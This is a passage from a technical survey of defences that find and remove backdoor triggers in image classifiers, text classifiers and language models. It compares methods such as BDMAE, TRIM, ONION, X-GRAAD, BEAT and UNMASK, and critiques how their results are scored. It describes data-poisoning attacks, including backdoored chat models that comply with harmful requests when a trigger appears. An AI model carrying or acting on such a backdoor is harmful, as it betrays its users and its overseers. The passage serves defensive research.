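The bracket is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't, and $m_{o,i}$ is 1 for hidden cells.

If a trigger fits inside one cell and the label changes exactly when a mask hides that cell, the cell gets a label score of about 0.75, because about 75% of masks hide it. An ordinary cell gains only from masks that hide both it and the trigger, so its score is about $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.56$, not far below the trigger's. If the trigger instead covers nine cells and works as long as any one of them is visible, the label changes only when a mask hides all nine. Only about 7% of masks do, which is fewer than two in 25, so the label score is based on very few label changes.

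The label score therefore works better for small triggers, and the image score for large or complicated ones. Large or complicated triggers differ from the restoration over a wide area, while a single odd pixel barely affects the similarity. In Sun and colleagues' tests with checkerboard triggers on CIFAR-10, the image score alone did badly on a one-pixel trigger, and the label score alone got worse as the trigger grew.

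### Favouring adjacent cells

Both scores are noisy, so BDMAE refines them using the assumption that a trigger is usually in one piece. It does this ten times for each score. Each time, it takes the $L$ most suspicious cells and picks half of them for a new mask, beginning with the highest score. It then keeps adding the cell with the largest value of

$$(S + 0.5\,a)\,\sigma$$

where $S$ is the cell's score, $a$ is 1 if the cell touches one that is already in the mask and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A cell with a score of 0.3 next to the mask counts as 0.8, ahead of an isolated cell with 0.6, unless the random factor reverses the order. The mask therefore tends to grow into connected patches, but not always the same ones.

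The autoencoder restores the cells under this mask, and the classifier labels the result. If the label changes, BDMAE adds 0.05 to the scores of the masked cells and subtracts 0.05 from those of the other half of the suspicious cells. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse. Over the ten steps, a trigger cell whose score rises every time gains 0.5, and a harmless cell whose score falls every time loses 0.5, so the gap between them can grow by 1. The refinement doesn't change the scores of any other cells, so scores don't rise across most of a clean image.

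To repair the picture, BDMAE averages the two refined scores and restores every cell whose average is above a threshold. It does this with five thresholds, from 0.6 down to 0.4, and blends the results. If the lowest one would select more than a quarter of the picture, it raises all five. This matters for large photographs, where the image score tends to be high everywhere because the autoencoder gets fine details wrong. In one test with 50 ImageNet classes, raising the thresholds increased clean accuracy from 67.5% to 73.0%.

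The table shows the results for the larger of two autoencoders. The triggers were coloured or white squares one to three pixels wide and, on the larger pictures, icons 15 pixels wide. Sun and colleagues used the same settings throughout.

| Pictures | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Triggered pictures labelled correctly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 91.1% |
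| German road signs | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 96.0% |
| Faces | 95.5% | 92.9% | 100% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 83.9% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 72.6% | 99.4% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 69.5% | 99.8% | 73.9% |

Attack success fell to 2.2% on faces and 3.9% on the ten ImageNet classes. BDMAE did less well against a faint patch of noise blended into the corner of the ImageNet pictures, reducing attack success from 68.4% to 14.3%.

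Combining the image and label scores is a compromise, and it doesn't always work better than using one score alone. With 50 ImageNet classes and a trigger two pixels wide, 52.9% of attacks got through with the image score alone, 0.3% with the label score alone, and 0.5% with the combination. Clean accuracy was also higher with the label score alone than with the combination (76.5% versus 72.7%). But a defender who doesn't know the trigger's size can't tell beforehand which score to drop.

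### Adding noise instead of cutting a hole

A defender can also rebuild a picture with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The defender adds enough noise to the suspect picture to hide the trigger, then has the model remove the noise. If the model was trained on clean pictures, it should restore the ordinary content without the trigger.

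Rebuilding the whole image damages too much of it. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure, an existing method that does this, on 500 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, about 16% of attacks still worked after DiffPure, compared with less than 1% after BDMAE. On face images, DiffPure changed expressions and features, which makes it unsuitable for a network that has to tell people apart.

May, Tatro and colleagues (2023), in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*, limit the damage by concentrating the noise on the regions that most influence the classifier's answer. Their method, Sancdifi, computes heatmaps with RISE, a black-box technique that hides random parts of the picture 2,000 times and records how the class probabilities change. It computes one heatmap for each of the five most likely classes and marks the top 5% of pixels in each, so it marks at most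 a quarter of the picture.

Sancdifi adds strong noise to the marked pixels, usually 300 steps out of a possible 1,000. While the diffusion model removes the noise, Sancdifi keeps resetting the other pixels to their original values, so the model can rebuild the marked region from intact surroundings. A second pass adds and removes only 100 steps of noise in the rest of the picture, in case the trigger is faint and spread out. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, this pass cut the success rate of attacks that use an invisible pattern across the whole picture from 84% to 20%.

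Sancdifi lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 7 on Tiny ImageNet when defending against an ordinary patch three pixels wide. It reduced the attack success rates to 12%, 1% and 3%, respectively. The 12% probably overstates how often the attack still worked. Most defences in the comparison ended up near 10% on ten classes and 1% on 100, which is what a perfect defence would score if the count included images that already belonged to the target class.

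The heatmaps help preserve clean accuracy. When May and colleagues applied 300 steps of noise to whole CIFAR-100 pictures, clean accuracy fell by 47 points, compared with 10 when they used the heatmaps. The diffusion model's training data also matters. They normally used a model trained on the same dataset as the classifier. With one trained on ImageNet, the loss on CIFAR-100 grew from 10 points to 24.

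### Inpainting as a test of influence

Februus and Sancdifi find the suspect region first and rebuild it afterwards. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published in September 2026, uses inpainting for the search as well:

1. Divide the picture into regions with Segment Anything, a general model that outlines objects and parts of objects.
2. Set aside every region that covers more than a quarter of the picture.
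3. Inpaint the remaining regions one at a time, and classify each version.
4. Flag every region whose replacement changes the label.
5. Go back to the original picture, inpaint all the flagged regions together, and return the new label.

This test replaces a region with plausible content instead of a grey block, so the label is less likely to change because of the covering itself. The result is also easier to interpret than BDMAE's, because only one region differs between the two pictures. The regions follow visible outlines, so a sticker should form its own region, whereas a cell in BDMAE's grid may contain half a sticker and a piece of the sign. However, if Segment Anything doesn't outline the trigger, TRIM has no trigger region to test.

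TRIM fills each gap in small images with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels. For large images, it uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, with a generic prompt. It also records the regions it has already judged, which saves time.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy illustrate the search with a stop sign that the classifier labels "turn left" because it carries a trigger. Painting over the letters one after another did not change the label, and neither did painting over either part of the pole. When TRIM painted over the trigger, the label changed to "stop". The letters had no influence here because the trigger alone determined the label, but they might have a lot of influence on a clean stop sign.

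Step 2 limits the region's size so that TRIM doesn't inpaint the main object of a clean picture, which would nearly always change the label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried limits from a tenth of the picture to no limit at all. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after the repair was 7.5% at a tenth, 2.1% at a fifth, 2.0% at three tenths and 8.5% without a limit. A strict limit excludes some triggers, so they stay in the picture. A loose limit can also help the attacker, because a picture that has lost its main object gets a more or less arbitrary label, and with ten classes that will sometimes be the target class.

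The main tests used a ResNet-50 and five kinds of attack. "Label-consistent" attacks keep the correct labels on the poisoned training images, and "dynamic" attacks vary the trigger's appearance and position. Each cell shows the value before and after TRIM.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | ImageNet-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
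| Fixed patch | 91.29% → 87.22% | 97.17% → 3.30% | 85.12% → 78.68% | 96.03% → 5.98% |
| Blended | 90.98% → 87.87% | 100% → 6.13% | 83.26% → 77.12% | 99.97% → 6.12% |
| Physical style | 93.72% → 84.50% | 99.99% → 4.70% | 79.75% → 78.37% | 88.64% → 5.18% |
| Label-consistent | 92.03% → 82.53% | 99.01% → 1.16% | 75.16% → 71.50% | 97.16% → 2.10% |
| Dynamic | 91.41% → 87.01% | 93.53% → 3.56% | 84.63% → 78.37% | 10.46% → 5.90% |
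| Average | 91.89% → 85.83% | 97.94% → 3.77% | 81.58% → 76.81% | 78.45% → 5.06% |

The dynamic attack on ImageNet-10 succeeded only 10.46% of the time with no defence, so there was little to defend against. With that attack excluded, TRIM lowered the average attack success rate on ImageNet-10 from 95.45% to 4.85%, a slightly better result than with it included. Repeating the tests with five random seeds changed the results by about a percentage point or less. ShrinkPad, a far simpler defence that shrinks the image and pads the edges, left average attack success rates of 8.82% on CIFAR-10 and 38.39% on ImageNet-10, and it lost much more clean accuracy than TRIM.

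Like any test that covers one region at a time, TRIM can miss two triggers if either alone is enough to produce the attacker's label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this, but when they put two triggers on CIFAR-10 images, TRIM still reduced attack success from 91.56% to 3.45%. Presumably one trigger usually dominated, so removing it changed the label.

Like SentiNet, TRIM can catch attacks that involve no backdoor. In one example, a classifier mislabeled an object because a sticky note on it named something else. TRIM removed the writing and recovered the right label. The evidence that TRIM works on such attacks is a handful of pictures, with no success rates.

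Finding the trigger's outline can also be a goal in itself. In 2026, Xue, Qian and Xu proposed a framework for this, called backdoor trigger segmentation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe it as a way to locate many kinds of trigger, but object that methods that only locate triggers don't check which regions cause the prediction and don't restore the correct label. A purifier could still use an accurate outline to inpaint only the trigger.

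### What the repair does to clean pictures

Nearly all the pictures that reach the carmaker's classifier are clean, so a small loss of clean accuracy may do more harm than a rare attack. The losses range from almost nothing to 13 percentage points. One clue to their cause is that some defended networks label triggered pictures more accurately than clean ones. After Februus, the German road-sign network labelled 96.64% of triggered pictures correctly but only 95.13% of clean ones. For Belgian signs, the figures were 96.98% and 95.60%. The gap was wider for BDMAE with 100 ImageNet classes, at 73.9% for triggered pictures and 69.5% for clean ones.

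A trigger makes a picture easier to repair, probably because it attracts the repair to itself. On a triggered picture, the heatmap or the label score points to the trigger, so removing that region leaves the sign underneath mostly intact. On a clean picture, the most influential region is part of the object, so the purifier removes the most useful part of the picture and has to estimate what was there.

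Sun and colleagues also ran BDMAE on networks without a backdoor, and clean accuracy with 100 ImageNet classes fell from 82.7% to 69.8%. This drop is almost the same as before, so the backdoor doesn't cause these losses. Their size depends heavily on how well the inpainting model fills in missing regions. With the smaller of the two autoencoders, clean accuracy on the backdoored networks was only 59.0%, about ten points lower than with the larger one. Better generative models should therefore reduce the loss, even with the same method for finding triggers.

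A false alarm does more direct damage in TRIM. Suppose a clean sign shows a speed limit of 30, and Segment Anything outlines the 3. Painting over the 3 leaves a 0 on a white background, which changes the label, so TRIM flags the 3 as a suspected trigger. The final repair paints over it again, and the carmaker gets the label for a sign without a 3. If TRIM flags only one region, the final image is essentially the one that changed the label. So when the original label was right, a false alarm almost always makes the final label wrong.

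The reported results fit this account. In the four tests for which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy give false positive rates, the rates were between 2.9% and 6.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 5.6 points. The loss can vary widely on German road signs, where small digits can determine the class. Clean accuracy fell from 97.03% to 95.78% on the network with a fixed patch and from 96.98% to 87.78% on the one with a physical-style trigger.

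TRIM's settings can make this much worse. One setting, the segmentation ratio, controls how many candidate regions are open to repair. On a subset of ImageNet-10, the undefended network had a clean accuracy of 79.1%. With TRIM, clean accuracy was 78.5% at a segmentation ratio of 0.15, 62.0% at 0.35 and 38.2% at 0.50, while attack success rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. Loosening the rule for reusing earlier judgements about similar regions reduced clean accuracy to 24.9%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy conclude that the method is robust across a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A defender without clean images also couldn't tell that a setting was wrong.

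The methods can be compared only roughly, because they were tested on different networks and images. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE lost less than one point of clean accuracy and TRIM lost about six. Each lost about five points on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but the subsets differed.

An overlay test should prevent many of these mistakes. A lone 3 pasted onto other road signs would rarely make the classifier read them as signs for a limit of 30, so the test would clear it and the purifier could leave the picture unchanged. BDMAE and TRIM can't run this test because they work without clean pictures. The carmaker has some, so it could test each suspect region and repair the picture only if the test flags that region.

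## Measuring the influence of words in text classifiers

Text classifiers can have backdoors too. Suppose a website uses one to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker can poison the classifier's training data by inserting a trigger word into some positive reviews and relabelling them negative. Researchers often use nonsense words such as "cf" or "tq" as triggers, or a short sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie". A defender can search for the trigger much as they would in an image, but using words instead of regions.

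### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method is a covering test, in which we delete each word in turn and classify the remaining text. In an invented example, a backdoored classifier labels the review "a brilliant film with cf wonderful acting" as negative.

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| a | 0.98 |
| brilliant | 0.99 |
| film | 0.98 |
| with | 0.98 |
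| cf | 0.04 |
| wonderful | 0.99 |
| acting | 0.97 |

Deleting "cf" lowers the probability by 0.94 and changes the label. Deleting any other word changes the probability by at most 0.01, so the label depends almost entirely on "cf".

A text has so few words that the defender can test each one. In SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the average sentence has about 19 words. Testing every word takes 20 runs of the classifier, whereas NEO tries 400 random positions on a single picture. Testing every pair of words takes only 171 more runs, which helps if the text contains two triggers and either one alone activates the backdoor. Testing every pair is harder for full-length reviews, which average about 230 words in the IMDb collection and so have more than 26,000 pairs.

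The drawback is that ordinary words often legitimately decide the label. In the review "the acting is dreadful", deleting "dreadful" might lower the probability of "negative" from 0.96 to 0.45. Small regions of a photograph rarely have that much influence, but a short review may contain only one opinion. An overlay test would help, as it does with pictures. The defender could insert the suspect word into clean positive reviews, where the trigger "cf" should change nearly every label and "dreadful" should change fewer. The test would separate triggers from ordinary words less cleanly than it does with pictures, though, because "dreadful" is evidence of a negative review wherever it appears.

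### Influence and oddity in earlier defences

Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, measured influence inside the classifier. An LSTM is a network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. They score word $w_i$ by

$$f(w_i) = \|h_i - h_{i-1}\|_\infty + \|h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{end}}^{(-i)}\|_\infty$$

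where $h_i$ is the hidden state after word $i$, $h_{\text{end}}$ is the final state, and $h_{\text{end}}^{(-i)}$ is the final state when word $i$ is missing. The bars stand for the largest change in any entry. The first term measures the word's immediate effect, and the second is a deletion test.

The method keeps the five highest-scoring words of each training text and looks for a word that scores high in many texts with the same label. It then deletes every text that has this word among its top five and retrains the classifier. On 24 poisoned datasets, this removed at least 91% of the poisoned texts, and at least 90% of the removed texts were poisoned. With the trigger "time flies like an arrow", most of the influence came from "flies" and "arrow". The method needs the training data, so it cannot help a website that bought its classifier.

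ONION, the best-known text defence, works on single inputs but measures something else. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use GPT-2, a separate language model, to compute the text's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text improbable. Each word's score is

$$p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ the perplexity without word $i$. ONION removes the words that score above a threshold, then passes the rest to the classifier.

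This score is computed without the classifier and measures how odd a word is, not how much influence it has. A misspelt name is odd but usually has no influence on the label. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the opposite case, in which the trigger is the ordinary word "entirely". The classifier relied mainly on "brilliant" in a clean review, but when "entirely" was added, that word had most of the influence.

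Using ONION, Qi and colleagues reduced attack success by an average of 56 percentage points and lost about one point of clean accuracy. In one test on SST-2, ONION removed an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, mostly rare words, with little effect on accuracy. The same test shows that a trigger can override the rest of the sentence. The attack succeeded every time ONION left the trigger in, no matter how many other words it removed, and 18% of the time when ONION removed the trigger.

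Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) returned to measuring influence in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*. Their method, AttDef, lets through texts in which another language model finds no word out of place. For the rest, it works backwards through the classifier's layers to divide the predicted class's score among the words, then masks the words with the largest shares.

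AttDef reduced attack success by 48 points on average and ONION by 44, but the results varied widely between datasets. On IMDb reviews, AttDef reduced it by 51 points and ONION by almost nothing, because removing one word from a long text hardly changes its perplexity. On tweets, ONION reduced it by 64 points and AttDef by only 24. Each tweet contained three triggers, which split the influence between them. With one trigger, AttDef's reduction rose to 61 points. Li and colleagues suspect that the main problem on tweets was unreliable influence scores for rare words, since AttDef worked against several triggers in other datasets.

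ONION also worked poorly when the trigger was a whole sentence. In their tests on SST-2, it reduced the success of the trigger "I watched this 3D movie" by only 4 points, while AttDef reduced it by 23. The sentence is fluent, so removing one word from it doesn't make the text much more probable.

### Combining attention and gradients

*Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, October 2025) combines two measures of influence in a method called X-GRAAD, which protects classifiers built on pre-trained language models such as BERT. These models are transformers that work on tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of image patches.

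In each attention step, every token divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens in the text. X-GRAAD averages these weights over the whole network. If $\bar a_{jk}$ is the average weight that token $j$ gives to token $k$, the attention that token $k$ receives is

$$A_k = \sum_j \bar a_{jk}$$

The second measure is the size of a gradient,

$$G_k = \left\| \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_k} \right\|_2$$

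where $z_y$ is the score of the predicted class before the network turns it into a probability, and $e_k$ is the list of numbers that represents token $k$. The token's combined score is

$$\text{score}(k) = (A_k - \bar A)\,\frac{G_k}{\bar G}$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar G$ are the averages over the text. Since every token gives out a total of 1, $\bar A$ is always 1. A token that receives less attention than average therefore gets a negative score, however large its gradient.

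Suppose that in the review above, "cf" receives attention of 2.8 and its gradient is 3.9 times the average. Its score is $(2.8 - 1) \times 3.9 = 7.0$. If "brilliant" receives attention of 1.1 and its gradient is 0.9 times the average, its score is $(1.1 - 1) \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

X-GRAAD gives each text the score of its highest-scoring token and flags the text if this exceeds a threshold, normally the 95th percentile of scores for clean texts. It then inserts or replaces one or two characters in the highest-scoring token, which might turn "cf" into "cxf", and classifies the text again. Like Februus, it doesn't check whether the repair changes the label.

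Das and colleagues tested three attacks, using rare words such as "cf", "mb" and "tq" as triggers. BadNets is the text version of the sticker attack. RIPPLES also adapts the training process to strengthen the backdoor, and LWS learns which words to substitute. The datasets were SST-2, IMDb and AG's News, a collection of news items in four classes. The table gives the lowest and highest remaining attack success rates across the three attacks.

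| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT | 0–2.7% | 0.2–9.0% | 0–0.3% |
| ALBERT | 0.2–20.1% | 0.1–6.0% | 0–0.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0–1.8% | 0.5–1.5% | 0.7–26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 10.8–22.4% | 8.6–26.2% | 2.1–48.5% |

On BERT, X-GRAAD did better than every other defence in the comparison. With SST-2, ONION left attack success rates of 12% to 15%, and PURE, which removes suspicious parts of the attention mechanism, left 15% to 44%. However, ordinary classification errors should have kept X-GRAAD's rates above zero. BERT mislabelled 7% to 9% of clean SST-2 reviews, presumably including some positive reviews that it labelled negative, the target class. Das and colleagues may have left such reviews out of the count.

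X-GRAAD's results are much weaker on DeBERTa. BadNets still succeeded 48.5% of the time on news items after X-GRAAD, but only 3.9% of the time after ONION. X-GRAAD mostly preserved clean accuracy, but for ALBERT under the LWS attack on SST-2, clean accuracy was 81.5%, at least nine points lower than with any other defence.

ALBERT also needed a different threshold, the 65th percentile, so X-GRAAD alters about a third of clean texts. Das and colleagues explain that ALBERT reuses one attention block in every layer, which makes its scores lower and less spread out. But a percentile adjusts to the scale of the scores, so lowering it should help only if the scores of clean and triggered texts overlap. A defender who has never seen a triggered text can't measure that overlap.

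In the tests on news items, combining attention and gradients worked better than using either alone. X-GRAAD also worked on some phrases, reducing the success of "a crimson echo" from 100% to 5.8% and of "james bond" from 83% to 2.2%. In each phrase, one token had most of the influence ("bond" scored 33), much as "flies" and "arrow" did in Chen and Dai's experiments. The triggers in these tests are still all short, rare words or phrases, and the method needs white-box access.

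### Triggers without a trigger word

An attacker can also use a style or sentence structure as the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks that rewrite a sentence in a particular style while keeping its meaning, and others that give it a particular syntactic form. If the trigger is a sentence that opens with an adverb, "sadly, the film drags" and "slowly, the plot unfolds" both contain it, although they share only the word "the". The classifier responds to the arrangement of the words, so a word-by-word search may find nothing, just as a region-by-region search may miss an image trigger spread over the whole picture.

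Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, tested a trigger of this form on a chat model. They report AUROC, the probability that a triggered input scores higher than a clean one. Word deletion had an AUROC of 44.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing, and ONION had 75.8%.

### Models that write text

A chat model returns a whole answer instead of one label, so deletion needs another way to measure the change. Yi and colleagues tested a version that compares the meaning of the answers before and after each deletion and takes the largest difference. The backdoors in their experiments made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Even when the trigger was a single word, deletion caught only 40% of triggered requests to Llama 3.1 8B on one set of harmful prompts, at a false positive rate of 5%. Yi and colleagues attribute such results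 to the lack of a fixed target, because the answer the attacker wants is different for every request.

Their own method, BEAT, resembles an overlay test on the whole input. It joins the suspect input to a harmful request that the model normally refuses, samples ten answers, and compares their first ten words with those of the usual refusals. If the input contains a trigger, the model tends to stop refusing. BEAT caught every triggered request in the main experiments at the same false positive rate, and its AUROC for the sentence-structure trigger was 93.7%. It needs only black-box access, but it doesn't show which words are the trigger, and it works only for backdoors that stop the model from refusing.

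The most direct use of word-level influence in a text generator comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and can fill in many positions at once. The method, UNMASK, blanks out one word of the prompt and measures how much the model's first predictions for the answer change. It averages the change over the five positions where it is largest, then multiplies this influence by

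$$\frac{m}{m + c}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model gives the word when it can use the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that sorts a list. The word "sorts" might have $c = 0.2$ and $m = 0.001$, so its influence counts for almost nothing. A trigger with $c = 0.002$ and $m = 0.004$ would keep two thirds of its influence.

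UNMASK therefore combines influence with a measure of oddity, and the experiments show why it needs both. In one setting, influence alone had an AUROC of 50.3%, no better than guessing, because answers legitimately depend on the content words of the prompt. In another, oddity alone caught 66% of triggered prompts, while the combination caught 99%. Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven methods adapted from other models.

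UNMASK requires a model that can fill in a blank anywhere in a text. Ordinary chat models cannot do this because they write from left to right. Few papers study the influence of single words in those models. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the output instead and flags an answer when the model produces a run of words with unusually high and steady confidence.

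## How detection is scored and what the scores support

SentiNet reports the share of images flagged, while Februus and BDMAE mostly report the share of attacks that still work after the image is repaired. Neither measure can be converted into the other. Neither directly gives the share of alarms that will be real, which the carmaker also needs to know.

### Flagging and repairing

A detector either flags a picture or lets it through. Its true positive rate is the share of triggered pictures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pictures it flags. A detector that flagged every picture would score 100% on both, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

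A repair method always returns a label, so researchers score it by clean accuracy and attack success rate, and compare both with the undefended network's.

A repair can lower the attack success rate without restoring the correct labels. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports poison accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that the classifier labels correctly after the repair. In one test on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger was a faint cartoon elephant blended into the whole picture. BDMAE reduced attack success from 84.44% to 0.68%, but the classifier labelled only 42.71% of the repaired pictures correctly.

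NEO both flags pictures and corrects labels. On road signs, Udeshi and colleagues report a true positive rate of 76% and an attack success rate of 7.1% with NEO running. The attack success rate can be lower than the 24% of attacks that NEO fails to flag because the two figures come from different sets of pictures, and a trigger that NEO misses does not always fool the classifier. The 7.1% also seems to describe only the flower, the most favourable of three triggers, with which 39 of 547 stop signs were still classified as speed-limit signs. The same count gives 12.8% for the bomb and 14.4% for the yellow square. Some of the attacks counted as successful are ordinary errors, since the network mistook 28 of these stop signs for speed-limit signs even without a trigger.

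Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, scored a filter both as a repair method and as a detector. The filter is a network that compresses each picture and rebuilds it, which tends to remove the trigger. To score it as a detector, they counted every label it changed as an alarm. With a perfect classifier, the false positive rate would equal the loss of clean accuracy, but their face classifier was only 79% accurate. The filter lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points but changed the labels of 18.9% of clean pictures. Many of those changes must have corrected a mistake or replaced one wrong label with another, which doesn't lower accuracy but still counts as a false alarm. The filter therefore looks much better when scored as a repair method than as a detector.

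### Which pictures the rates include

Chou and colleagues left out the 32 faces on which the attack failed, so SentiNet's 99.2% detection rate is 365 out of 368. If those 32 were included and SentiNet flagged none of them, the rate would be 91.3%. Leaving them out is reasonable because a failed attack does no harm, but not every paper does so. *IDEA* (2026), which studies backdoors in software agents that operate apps through screenshots, uses both conventions. It says that two of its tables are not comparable, partly because one covers all triggered steps and the other covers only those where the agent acted on the trigger.

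Two figures for the same experiment can be calculated from different sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% and a poison accuracy of 10% for an undefended network. These add up to more than 100%, so the attack success rate must exclude pictures that belong to the target class, and the poison accuracy must include them.

The 2020 version of the SentiNet paper opens with an average true positive rate of 96.22%. This is the mean of five results:

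$$\frac{99.2 + 99.2 + 85.0 + 98.5 + 99.2}{5} = 96.22$$

The first two results come from the same trojaned face network, tested once with random noise as the inert pattern and once with a checkerboard. The last two are for adversarial patches on a network without a backdoor. The results therefore cover only two distinct backdoored models, at 99.2% and 85.0%. Their mean is 92.1%, but two models are too few for an average to mean much. The overall average excludes the paper's 93.7% result for a printed patch, which would lower it to 95.8%.

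These percentages are based on small counts. In this version of the paper, there were 134 successful attacks on road signs, not the 130 in the earlier table, and SentiNet caught 114 of them. The 0.3% false positive rate on faces is one false alarm in 400 pictures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.006% to 1.4% for the true rate.

### When triggers are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often triggers turn up. If $\pi$ is the share of incoming pictures that contain one, then

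$$\Pr[\text{trigger} \mid \text{alarm}] = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Nobody knows $\pi$ for road signs. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000. Out of a million pictures, 100 then contain a trigger and 999,900 do not. At the rates SentiNet reached on faces, 99 of the triggers set off an alarm, and so do about 3,000 clean pictures. Only about 3% of the alarms are real.

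| Detector and test | TPR, FPR | Real alarms per million pictures | False alarms per million pictures | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet, faces | 99.2%, 0.3% | 99 | 3,000 | 3.2% |
| SentiNet, road signs | 85.0%, 13.1% | 85 | 131,000 | 0.06% |
| NEO, road signs | 76%, 1.77% | 76 | 17,700 | 0.4% |
| STRIP, patches on screenshots | 93.7%, 1.1% | 94 | 11,000 | 0.8% |

The last row uses a recent result from *IDEA*, in which STRIP detected patch triggers well but caught at most 16.9% of triggers of any other kind.

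In NEO's own test, 38 of its 46 alarms (83%) were correct. The detector and its error rates are the same as in the table, but Udeshi and colleagues put the trigger on 10% of the pictures. They meant this to resemble a real deployment, where an attacker alters a small percentage of the inputs, though 10% is a lot for a camera that films ordinary streets all day.

The number of false alarms hardly depends on the attacker. A false positive rate of 0.3% means one false alarm for every 333 clean pictures, so a car that checked ten pictures a second would get one about every 33 seconds. If 1 picture in 10,000 contained a trigger, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 clean pictures with no false alarms. The SentiNet test used 400 faces, and the uncertainty this leaves about the false positive rate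 alone means the share of real alarms could be anywhere from 0.7% to about 60%.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but some scores are too coarse for this to work. Two detectors tested in *IDEA* had scores with only a few possible values. Limiting their false positives to 1% raised the threshold to the highest possible score, and neither detector then flagged any input, clean or triggered. An overlay test with ten clean pictures, like that of Zhou and colleagues, has only eleven possible results and could have the same problem.

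An alarm that is correct 3% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the probability of a trigger from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 30. That justifies running a slower second check, but not braking the car.

Repair methods can be judged by comparing the number of attacks they stop with the number of wrong labels they add. In its designers' tests, Februus lowered clean accuracy on German road signs by 1.65 percentage points. If 1 picture in 10,000 carried a trigger, Februus would stop about 100 attacks per million pictures and add about 16,500 wrong labels. Stopping an attack may be worth many ordinary errors, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous moment, but it would have to be worth about 165 of them for the repair to break even.

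### Retests of Februus and SentiNet

Februus did far worse when Do and colleagues reran it in 2022 than when Doan and colleagues, who designed it, tested it with other triggers. The patch attack used by Do and colleagues had 20 different patches as triggers, each with its own position. The table compares the two groups' results.

| Pictures | Clean accuracy lost, original test | Clean accuracy lost, retest | Attack success left, original test | Attack success left, retest |
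|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 points | 49.2 points | 0.25% | 12.6% |
| German road signs | 1.7 points | 35.3 points | 0% | 21.0% |
| Handwritten digits | – | 39.1 points | – | 96.2% |
| Celebrity faces | – | 18.8 points | – | 43.0% |

Even on networks without a backdoor, Februus lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 42.0 points on road signs, so the backdoor does not explain the lost accuracy. Do and colleagues attribute the loss to Februus cutting out harmless regions that matter for the label.

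However, they tested a slightly different method. The published code had no script for training the inpainting network, so they filled the holes with a standard function from the OpenCV image library, which probably restores a sign less well than a network trained on signs.

Do and colleagues also chose the settings for Februus differently. Doan and colleagues had set the heatmap threshold so that clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Do and colleagues instead picked the combination of threshold and classifier layer that best restored the correct labels of pictures with the patches, then kept it for all other attacks. They found that both settings greatly affect performance. A low threshold removes more triggers but damages more clean pictures, and so do the last layers, because their heatmaps usually mark broad regions. Part of the huge loss of clean accuracy in the retest therefore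 comes from the rule for choosing the settings. Under the original rule, Februus would have kept more of its clean accuracy and probably let more attacks through.

The retest is therefore weak evidence against Februus when it uses its own inpainting network. It is better evidence that the method is sensitive to its settings, which the carmaker would have to choose without having seen a trigger.

SentiNet's results also vary with the trigger. In the earlier test in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, SentiNet missed between 0% and 35.2% of triggers, depending on the network. With optimized triggers, it missed 37.1%, 63.8%, 74.4% and 99.7% on four networks, because Grad-CAM again failed to find the trigger. In the worst case, it flagged 0.3% of triggered pictures and 6.5% of clean ones, so an alarm made it more likely that the picture was clean.

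### Newer comparisons

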